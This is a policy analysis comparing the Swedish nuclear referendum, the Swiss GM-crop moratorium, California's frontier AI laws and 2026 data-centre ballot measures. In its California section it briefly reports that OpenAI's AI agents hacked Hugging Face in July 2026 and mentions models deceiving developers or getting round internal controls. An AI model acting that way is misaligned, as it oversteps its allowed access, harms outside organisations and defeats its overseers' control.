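In 1970 and 1971 every party in the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, supported a plan to build eleven reactors. The Centre Party withdrew its support in 1973, and the dispute that followed cut across the usual division between left and right. The non-socialist Centre Party and the Communists opposed nuclear power, while the Social Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives supported it. In 1978 a coalition government resigned because its parties could not agree on the issue. Within days of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, Olof Palme, the Social Democratic leader, accepted the anti-nuclear movement's old demand for a referendum.

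The Riksdag chose three options, known as lines. Statistics Sweden's report of the results, *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), contains their full texts.

- Line 1, which the Conservatives backed, would phase out nuclear power as fast as the need for electricity, jobs and prosperity allowed. In the meantime Sweden would use up to twelve reactors, of which six were already running and the rest were finished or under construction.
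- Line 2, which the Social Democrats and Liberals backed, had the same text on the front. The back added energy conservation, limits on electric heating in new homes, a safety study of each reactor, public ownership of nuclear plants and a tax on excess profits from hydropower.
- Line 3, which the Centre Party, Communists and Christian Democrats backed, would close the six running reactors within ten years and never start the others.

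Lines 1 and 2 therefore offered almost the same nuclear policy. They differed mostly on who should own power stations and how to save energy, and the Conservatives could not accept the part about public ownership. *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2013) also gives a tactical reason for the split. The Social Democrats and Conservatives did not want to campaign for a joint option, and they thought two "pro-nuclear" lines would do better against a single anti-nuclear one. The Centre Party and the Communists voted against having three options and lost, so the parties with the most votes in parliament designed a referendum in which they were also competing.

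No option let voters keep nuclear power indefinitely, even though the Conservatives, in Holmberg and Hedberg's view, never really supported a phase-out. This was probably because a permanent nuclear industry would have been unpopular. In 1980, 66 per cent of Swedes wanted to abolish nuclear power in the long run and 30 per cent wanted to keep using it. Promising to expand first and close later appealed to more people, and it also held together the Social Democrats, whose supporters were divided. Critics later complained in a Riksdag motion that the party had stood for both phase-out and expansion. Holmberg and Hedberg agree that it sent both messages, and say it did so deliberately and successfully.

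### One result, several majorities

Turnout was 75.6 per cent. Line 2 came first with 39.1 per cent, followed by Line 3 with 38.7 per cent and Line 1 with 18.9 per cent. The top two were separated by 22,433 votes, far fewer than the 157,103 blank ballots. No line won a majority, but any two combined had one.

| Lines counted together | Share of valid votes | What voters seem to have chosen |
|---|---|---|
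| 1 and 2, against 3 | 58.0% to 38.7% | Up to twelve reactors, with no fixed closing date |
| 2 and 3, against 1 | 77.8% to 18.9% | More energy conservation and more work on renewable energy |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 96.7% | An eventual end to nuclear power |

People have used all of these sums. Less than two weeks after the vote, the CIA told the US Treasury in *Sweden* (1980) that Swedes had accepted expansion "by a wide margin", 58 per cent to 39. Bergenäs's *Sweden reverses nuclear phase out* describes the vote as a rejection of nuclear power. The Swedish anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen adds Lines 2 and 3 together to argue that parliament should have limited electric heating in new buildings, where it instead became much more common.

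Splitting the slower phase-out into two lines was risky. If 11,217 people had switched from Line 2 to Line 3, Line 3 would have come first. Newspapers could have reported that Swedes wanted their reactors closed within ten years, even though nearly 58 per cent would still have voted to start up more reactors.

Line 2 was still probably the most widely acceptable option. It would have lost a straight contest with Line 3 only if more than half of Line 1's voters had preferred rapid closure to Line 2, which had the same nuclear policy as Line 1. It would have lost to Line 1 only if about three-quarters of Line 3's voters had backed Line 1. Neither seems likely, but nobody can be sure, because the ballot did not let voters rank the three lines.

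The apparently contradictory majorities may also have reflected sincere views. In surveys from the 1980s, a fair number of Swedes called themselves supporters of nuclear power but wanted to use the existing plants for as long as possible and then stop. For them, it made sense to vote for twelve reactors and an eventual phase-out.

A ballot on AI development strategies could easily produce a similarly ambiguous result. Suppose 35 per cent of voters chose full speed, 35 per cent pacing and 30 per cent a pause. Counting the pacing votes with those for full speed would give a 70 per cent majority for continuing to build frontier AI, while counting them with those for a pause would give a 65 per cent majority for slowing down. Politicians could claim a mandate for either. Asking voters separately whether to slow down and whether to stop would leave politicians less room to choose how to interpret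 the result.

### What the parties did to Swedish opinion

Holmberg and Hedberg report that about three-quarters of Swedish voters chose a line their own party backed. Line 3 was the choice of 90 per cent of Centre Party supporters and 90 per cent of Communist supporters, and 74 per cent of Social Democrats chose Line 2. Liberal supporters were the least likely to follow their party, with 45 per cent choosing Line 2, 28 per cent Line 3 and 21 per cent Line 1.

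Parties also changed people's views. At the September 1979 election, opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by 5 percentage points. By the referendum six months later, supporters led by 9 points, and about four in five of those who had changed sides had moved towards their party's position. But by 1982 opponents led again, by 6 points, partly because Social Democrats who had disliked nuclear power in 1979 but voted for Line 2 went back to disliking it.

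Following a party is a reasonable shortcut for someone with no time to study reactor safety, and most voters knew which line each party supported. But the campaign's effect wore off within two years, while the decision was supposed to guide policy for decades.

The delay between the accident and the vote probably helped. Three Mile Island had turned 5 to 10 per cent of Swedes against nuclear power, but that shift had vanished by the autumn of 1979. The much worse Chernobyl accident in 1986 moved opinion by 10 to 20 points, and most of that shift faded within a year. The Fukushima accident in 2011 moved it by about 20 points, but only 5 remained two months later. Voters should take accidents into account, since they are real evidence about safety, but a referendum held within weeks of Three Mile Island would have recorded an opinion that many people soon abandoned. The same could happen if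 a government called a vote on AI straight after an incident like the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### Parliament's reading and the reversals

The Riksdag decided in 1980 that Sweden would switch off all its reactors by 2010. None of the three ballots included the 2010 deadline. Lines 1 and 2 set conditions for closing reactors but no date, and Line 3 called for closing them within ten years. While the phase-out was official policy, power companies started up six more reactors, as the winning side had proposed, the last in 1985.

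After Chernobyl, the Riksdag decided to close the first two reactors in the mid-1990s. Opponents argued in a Riksdag document that closing them early would contradict the referendum. In 1991 the Social Democrats, Liberals and Centre Party kept 2010 as the final closure date but agreed not to start closing reactors until renewable electricity was available at reasonable prices. The IAEA Bulletin (1991), from the International Atomic Energy Agency, attributed the change of mood partly to weariness after fifteen years of argument and partly to cost, since reactors typically generated half of Sweden's electricity.

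A new agreement in 1997 dropped the 2010 deadline, though it also led to the closure of the two reactors at Barsebäck, near Malmö, in 1999 and 2005. In 2010, the year the last reactor was supposed to shut down, the Riksdag repealed the phase-out. According to the Riksdag's *Kärnkraften*, its industry committee backed lifting the ban on new reactors from January 2011. Companies could build up to ten to replace old ones. *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg 2017) reports that policy turned against nuclear power again when a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 2014. The government that took over in 2022 set out to expand nuclear power.

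Public opinion had moved too. The share of Swedes who wanted to abolish nuclear power in the long run fell from 66 per cent in 1980 to 31 per cent in 2008. Much of that fall, from 57 per cent in 1998 to 33 per cent in 2005, came while the Barsebäck reactors were closing. In a poll in late 2004, 60 per cent called the second closure a bad idea and 29 per cent a good one. Holmberg and Hedberg think it is easier to oppose something when it is abstract and far off than to accept the consequences when the time comes. Their surveys support this. In 1998 a majority wanted an eventual phase-out, but a majority also wanted it to start later than planned or never.

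By 2010 nobody under 48 had been old enough to vote in the 1980 referendum. It is hard to see why its result should still have bound them, especially as the ballot had been advisory. But a parliament that sets aside a popular vote without holding another can be accused of ignoring the people. Around 2000 a Riksdag committee saw no reason for a second referendum, although three parties entered a reservation about the result of the first. If the original decision had included a review date, both sides would have had an agreed time to reopen it.

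### A five-year Swiss ban that will last 25 years

Swiss voters had a yes-or-no question, the usual form for American ballot measures too, including those of 2026 on data centres and chatbots. The measure, an initiative, proposed a five-year constitutional moratorium on growing GM plants commercially and on using GM animals to produce food. It passed on 27 November 2005 with majorities of both voters and cantons, the states that make up Switzerland. The yes vote is usually given as about 55.7 per cent.

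Despite its campaign name, "for GMO-free agriculture", the moratorium allowed researchers to run field trials and companies to market GM food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

The Swiss ban on growing GM crops was due to end in November 2010. The Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) proposed extending it by three years to allow time to develop the scientific basis for a decision. Parliament agreed, and later extended the ban to 2017 as part of a debate on farm policy. The next extension ran to 2021. According to the Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, the government wanted this extension so it could write rules to protect GM-free farming and consumer choice, and work out how to group GM crops in designated areas. It offered to prepare a legal framework for growing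 GM crops if consumers became more accepting of them and farmers showed real interest.

The fourth extension ran to the end of 2025. The National Council, the lower house, approved it by 144 votes to 27, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*, and refused to exempt gene editing. Before it expired, a committee of the lower house wanted to extend the ban only to 2027, but the government asked for 2030, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. By then the stated reason for extending the ban was that a special law on new breeding techniques was not ready, so letting the ban lapse would leave what Swissinfo called a "legal vacuum". The lower house voted for 2030 by 153 to 42. In June 2025 the upper house passed the extension with no votes against and two abstentions, according to Wild beim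 Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering* (2025).

Renewing a moratorium is easier than ending one. Swiss politicians could extend the ban by changing a date. To end it, they had to agree on how far apart to keep GM and other fields, who would pay for contamination and how to treat gene editing. Ending the ban could also hurt farmers who sold GM-free produce, and no Swiss farmer had a GM crop to defend. The Cambridge moratorium on genetic research ended after about seven months because a board had to report to the council and two powerful universities were waiting for its answer.

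A pause on AI training would probably be closer to Cambridge in this respect, with large companies pressing to end it from the first day. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to sustain, since no customers would yet depend on the technology.

Business groups have pressed for an end to the Swiss moratorium. economiesuisse, the national business federation, calls its continuation a bad sign for Switzerland as a place to innovate. In June 2026 the European Parliament cleared the way for growing some precision-bred plants in the EU, and the industry association scienceindustries responded in *New breeding methods* (2026) by demanding looser Swiss rules. Opposing campaigners launched a new initiative in September 2024 to keep the rules strict, according to AgbioInvestor's *Swiss GMO Moratorium to be Extended* (2024), so Swiss voters may vote on the issue again.

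### What the researchers found

In the year of the vote, the government asked the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public research funder, to study the release of genetically modified (GM) plants. The resulting programme, NRP 59, cost 12 million Swiss francs, and its research ran from 2007 to 2011, according to the foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*. Its subjects included the environment, farm economics, consumers, and whether GM and conventional crops could coexist on small Swiss farms.

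The final report appeared in August 2012. Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn't ready for GM plants* summarises its main conclusions:

- On present knowledge, GM plants harm neither human health nor the environment. One type of insect-resistant maize may even reduce poisonous moulds in food.
- Farms with and without GM crops can coexist in Switzerland, and the cost of keeping them apart is low compared with the total cost of production.
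- Farmers would gain little money from the GM varieties then available, though that could change with more pests or better crops.
- Only a quarter of consumers would buy GM food, but 80 per cent wanted people to be free to choose between it and conventional food.

GMWatch's *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012) reports that a Swiss group critical of genetic engineering called the report biased and said that the programme had not assessed long-term risks. GMWatch itself campaigns against GM crops, and its claim that the findings rest on industry data needs evidence beyond the headline. The complaint about long-term risks is stronger, because the programme acknowledged this gap on its own website and could not have filled it in four years of research.

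### Whether the Swiss ignored the evidence

Supporters of GM crops have good grounds for saying that politicians changed their reasons for the ban. The government asked for time for scientists to do their research. The scientists reported that they had found no harm, and parliament then extended the ban four more times. As the scientific reason weakened, politicians relied on consumers' reluctance and later on a gap in the law, so it is difficult to name a finding that would have ended the ban.

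The moratorium also does little for public health, since shops may sell imported GM food. Consumers don't need it to have a choice, either, if GM and non-GM farms can coexist cheaply. Shoppers who dislike GM food could still buy something else, and farmers who want a crop that needs less fungicide could grow it. Under the headline "What are we afraid of?", Swissinfo reported that the head of Switzerland's federal body for agricultural research was frustrated by one of the government's plans to extend the moratorium.

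Defenders of the ban can argue from the same facts. The moratorium stopped commercial growing but allowed people to eat GM food and scientists to run field trials, which suggests that many of its supporters cared about what kind of farming Switzerland should have. Voters who thought GM food was poisonous would have wanted to ban eating it, and voters hostile to the science would have wanted to ban field trials.

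Bernard Nicod, a farmer on the executive committee of the Swiss Farmers' Association, gave Swissinfo reasons of this kind. He did not oppose genetic engineering in principle, but he worried that farmers would depend on one or two multinational seed suppliers. He also worried that Swiss produce, which competes with produce from neighbouring countries by being grown differently, would "disappear into the crowd". Toxicity studies would not address the first worry or reassure a shopper who pays extra for traditional farming.

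The plan for NRP 59, published by the Swiss National Science Foundation, took the goals of Swiss farm and environmental policy as given and called for research on how GM plants could serve them, so the programme was not designed to settle such questions. Its finding that farmers would gain little also supports the defenders, because it means the country gave up little to have the farming it preferred. In an earlier federal research programme, a group led by the ethicist Klaus Peter Rippe examined how to judge the release of GM organisms. According to the official statement quoted by Swissinfo, neither a strong precautionary principle nor a simple comparison of costs and benefits was adequate.

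The defenders have the better case about the original vote. Voters in 2005 could not have ignored research that began in 2007, and five years was a modest delay. Their case is weaker for the extensions after 2012, because some claims about the kind of farming people want are predictions. Nicod said that GM crops would doom organic farming and that the researchers had left out the cost of keeping GM and non-GM crops apart. But the researchers did study that cost and found it low. That finding is a reason to reconsider for people who oppose GM crops because they expect organic farms to disappear, but not for people who simply don't want GM crops in the Swiss countryside.

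The gap in knowledge about long-term effects gave cautious people another reason to wait. Switzerland lost little by waiting, because farmers elsewhere were growing 160 million hectares of GM crops by 2011 and the Swiss could learn from their experience without planting any themselves.

Swiss GM crops came much closer to gaining scientific consensus on their safety than to gaining strong public support, and the ban stayed. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only when both conditions are met. Anyone drafting such a prohibition should decide beforehand whether public reluctance would be enough to keep it in force after the safety question had been answered.

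## An elected legislature chooses: California's frontier AI laws from 2024 to 2026

In California, legislators rather than voters made the rules for frontier AI. Their decisions matter far outside the state because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there.

California's legislators had several approaches to choose from. The strictest imposes safety duties on developers and makes them liable for neglecting those duties. A milder approach, public disclosure, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents, and the state counts on publicity to keep them careful. Independent audits have an outsider check whether what a company publishes is true. Much of the industry preferred a single federal rule that would replace state laws, and such a rule could include any of these measures or none.

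### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, so it would not have applied to most start-ups and university researchers. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The developer would also have had to assess the model and determine that it posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024). Developers would have had 72 hours to report to the state any incident that made such harm more likely, including a model acting on its own.

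SB 1047 would have required developers to hold back any model they could not show was safe enough. This made it a conditional form of pacing, though it set no general limit on the speed of AI development. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 and the Assembly passed it 48–16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Supporters and opponents each cited polls that seemed to show public support for their position. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he wrote that a law focused on the most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it might hold back useful innovation.

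Newsom was right that training cost is a crude measure of danger. But this is an odd reason for a veto, because it supports covering more models, and a year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold. His real objections were probably to the liability and the duties that began before training. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to opposition from the tech industry.

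Overriding a veto requires the votes of two-thirds of all members in each house. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes, but its Assembly total was six short of the 54 needed, and the legislature did not attempt an override. One official had stopped a bill that three-quarters of the voting Assembly members supported, though a governor, unlike any single legislator, answers to voters across the whole state. But Newsom could not run for a third term, so Californians had no direct way to reward or punish him for the decision.

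### An expert report and a second bill

Newsom announced an advisory effort on the same day, according to California Compute. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the working group that followed. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June.

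The group took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect incident reports. Part of its argument drew on the history of tobacco companies, which had known a great deal about the harms of smoking and kept it from the public. AI companies likewise hold most of the evidence about their own models, so a legislature will learn only what they choose to disclose unless it requires them to share more.

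In Cambridge, lay people had questioned experts and then reached a verdict. California had experts set out the options and left the choice to politicians, which kept the safety evidence fairly separate from the decision about how much risk to accept.

Wiener already had another bill in progress. The Senate had passed it 37–0 before the Assembly took it up that July, as California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records. He added the main disclosure duties only after that vote, so the Senate's unanimity says little about support for them. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January. Its main duties are these:

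- Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and must follow it.
- Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.
- They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

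*California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) described the disclosure and whistleblower rules as a significant step, though they were a smaller step than Wiener had planned. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists his concessions. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm. The bill no longer required risk assessments for models that developers use internally, though large developers must still send the state summaries of any such assessments they make. It also stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so no Californian city can now do what Cambridge did in 1977.

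In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames tech industry lobbying for the weaker bill. He argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the late amendments left too few employees eligible for protection. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democrats, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. OpenAI wanted companies that met looser federal or international guidelines to be exempt from California's rules.

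Bargaining of this kind is normal, and the committee's published list shows what Wiener conceded. But reading about a concession afterwards is much less useful than having a lobbyist in the building when legislators agree to it.

SB 53 also lets each company write the rules it must obey. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards promised in its framework. Whether or not the claim is right, it shows a weakness in the law's design, because violations are harder to identify when a company's framework is vague than when it makes detailed promises.

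### The hack that the law did not cover

SB 53 was less than seven months old when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and the public learned who was responsible because OpenAI said so. The late amendments to the bill are one likely reason the attack wasn't covered, since under the final text, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured.

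On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition is narrow and would not cover a model that only deceived its own developers during a test. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company separately asked for better protection against models that get round internal controls.

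OpenAI also had a commercial reason to ask. Its tighter security had taken "substantial engineering work", according to an August article in Fortune (2026), and a company that already has safeguards benefits if the law requires its rivals to add them. The proposal may still be good, but legislators should be careful about letting OpenAI define which incidents count.

Wiener now says that leaving such attacks out of the narrower law was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack, since it covered models before release and counted a model acting on its own as an incident if doing so raised the risk of serious harm. The bill might not have prevented the attack, but the state would have had a right to hear about it instead of depending on OpenAI's goodwill.

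### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

By the time the legislative session ended, ten days after OpenAI's request, legislators had returned to another idea in SB 1047, third-party audits, which Wiener had dropped from SB 53. In February he had predicted that audits might come back under the next governor, but a version came back under Newsom, who signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system of independent verification organisations to assess whether AI models comply with laws and standards. The state's Government Operations Agency will set rules for their qualifications and independence. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors, who from 2029 will have to register, meet standards of independence and keep their records for at least ten years.

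The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney says that SB 813 carries out one of the working group's main recommendations. It also calls SB 813 the first such law in the nation, though according to Mondaq, Connecticut and Virginia came before California. The office describes the framework as voluntary, so frontier developers can decline an independent assessment. By contrast, SB 1119, signed the next day, requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo child-safety audits.

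AI safety groups supported SB 813 and tech trade associations opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI broke with the trade associations and backed both audit bills, according to the *Washington Examiner* article "OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation."

A voluntary system can still do some good. Insurers or large customers might insist on an assessment, and a later law could make one compulsory without a wait of years for qualified auditors. Until then, companies that expect to pass are the most likely to volunteer.

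### Washington's attempts to override the states

A ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Republicans in Congress put into a budget bill in 2025, would have blocked California's laws. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it, and a second attempt to pass a ban, through the annual defence bill, also failed. Critics objected that "you can't preempt something with nothing", as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute put it in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). The ban would have stopped states from regulating without creating federal rules in their place.

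Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". A president cannot cancel a state law by order, since only Congress can pre-empt it. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, making the same point.

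However, pressure can lead a state to change its law even when no legal power compels it to. Colorado faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department over its 2024 AI law and rewrote it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

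There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The group estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The democratic argument is better than the financial one. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules on training affect people in Ohio who cannot vote for California's legislature. Pre-emption helps with this problem only if Congress writes a rule.

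In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have done so. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This requirement is much stronger than California's voluntary system. Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, a union federation, objected to its limits on states, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

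The sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would still have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). After the November midterms, Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor", which would let states keep stricter laws.

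Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can stop Congress from pre-empting state laws but cannot pass a national law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. They also lack the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override a veto by Trump, who has just chosen a voluntary accord with the companies. His executive order also stays in force, as the law firm Jones Walker points out in *AI After The Midterms* (2026).

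### What AI money bought in the midterms

Two networks of political committees, both with money from the AI industry, tried to shape the new Congress. The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* adds details about the donors.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
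|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half the money; other safety advocates |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its better record does not mean that voters liked its policies. Both networks spent mostly on primaries, where fewer people vote. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that put their primary spending at $50.7 million by late October. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

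In the best-known contest, a Democratic primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's frontier AI law. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost, so money alone cannot explain the result. The result could still discourage other state legislators, who may not be able to count on $15 million in support.

The industry did badly elsewhere. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's original law, both won seats in Congress with help from Public First. Committees tied to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the account, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron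 Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who ended up supporting state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Public First's money is also a problem, even for people who share its aims. Anthropic may sincerely want strict rules, but it also sells frontier models and would be subject to those rules, as would its competitors. Congress would not obviously be better placed to judge AI companies if it owed favours to one of them rather than to another's president and investors.

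### Where representation worked and where it failed

California's legislators learned as they went along, which is hard to do through a referendum. They lost one bill, waited for an expert report, passed a weaker bill, and began to build an audit system as that bill's gaps became clear. Sweden's 1980 referendum had no equivalent of Wiener, a named sponsor who worked on the subject for three years and could admit that his own law left something out.

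Legislatures can also compel people to give evidence. Congressional committees can subpoena a reluctant company, which neither the Cambridge board nor the Korean panel could do. Senator Ed Markey has promised a large number of subpoenas. If used well, this power would reduce legislators' dependence on company information more than another voluntary framework would.

Elections are a less precise form of accountability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two issues, and someone angry about electricity bills may have no view on how fast companies should train models. Wiener's voters were also choosing a representative on housing, health care and much else. A congressional election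 covers far more issues than the Swedish ballot, which combined nuclear power with public ownership.

The more serious failure is that blocking a law is much easier than passing one. A governor, 41 senators or a president can each stop a bill, so an industry that wants no rules needs to win over only one of them. In Switzerland, the difficulty of agreeing on new rules helped preserve the ban on GM crops. Frontier AI development continues unless legislators act, so the same difficulty helps companies set their own pace.

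## Ballot votes of 2026 on data centres and chatbots

In 2026 residents of dozens of American towns used initiatives, and referendums on their councils' decisions, to limit data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. In California, OpenAI and a children's advocacy group drew up rival initiatives on chatbots. None of these measures was about how fast companies should develop AI, so the results are only indirect evidence of voters' views on that question.

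### Forty-six votes out of 47

By mid-November voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres and taken the restrictive side in 46, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), from the election reference site Ballotpedia. Six of the votes came earlier in the year. In June, for example, Monterey Park in California voted by 86 per cent to 14 to ban data centres, including one that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

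The other 41 votes took place on 3 November, in ten states. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts them by type:

| What voters had to decide | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| New zoning, voter approval of big projects, or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
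| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement in favour of them | 7 | Failed |
| Permission for a particular site or agreement | 6 | Failed |
| Extra review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Fewer than half of the measures were bans, and nine had no legal force. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) therefore greatly exaggerates by describing all ten states as voting for bans.

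Press counts differ mostly because reporters counted different things. Ohio had 21 measures but only 18 communities voting, because the city of Wilmington voted on four. Early reports also missed places that were still counting votes. Nationwide, the polling firm Redbud Consulting found 45 measures and Ballotpedia found 41, with one industry win in each count. Redbud Consulting added local reporting and another organisation's list to Ballotpedia's (*Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026), so it may have included measures that Ballotpedia left out.

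The political scientist Barbara Trish points out in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* that the margins were large, averaging 49 percentage points, and that both Republican and Democratic towns voted for bans. But these towns are not a representative sample of the country, because most of the votes took place where residents were already unhappy enough to collect signatures. Citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's list in September, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026).

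Three more towns had votes scheduled for December. On the 1st, Clarksville, Arkansas, was to decide whether to uphold two bond authorisations, together worth up to $55 billion, for a data centre project. Hollis, Maine, had a moratorium on its ballot for the 8th. On the 15th, Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on banning large data centres, after more than 700 residents signed a petition. Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026) reports that Stark Power has proposed a $3.4 billion project there.

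### Size limits in Ottawa, Kansas, and Trenton, Ohio

In December 2024, Ottawa, Kansas, signed a contract to sell land to the developer Lightfield Energy, which wanted to build a 300-acre data centre. Residents formed a group called Ottawa United and petitioned for an ordinance against it. The city commission did not act on the petition, so two residents sued, and in October a judge ruled that voters would decide. O'Shea Becker reports in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban* that 71.85 per cent voted for the ordinance.

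The ordinance imposes a ten-year ban within city limits on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Many measures elsewhere used the same threshold, which is meant to allow ordinary data centres but exclude the huge ones that serve AI. Critics doubt that the threshold has a clear technical basis and say it is hard to measure, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*.

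Supporters of the ban in Ottawa argued that they did not know enough about the effects of a large data centre, and that ten years would give them time to get answers and write rules. The city manager regretted that Ottawa could no longer compete for the more advanced developments coming to the region, but said the city would keep looking for jobs and property tax relief. The commission had cancelled the Lightfield contract before the vote, so the ban did not stop an active project. The commission cannot change the ordinance for ten years, but voters can.

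KCUR's *Kansans fear impacts of data centers despite promise of economic benefits* (2026) reported in August that at least three Kansas cities besides Ottawa had sued residents over data centre petitions. Two of the three, El Dorado and Emporia, voted for bans anyway. The third was Edgerton.

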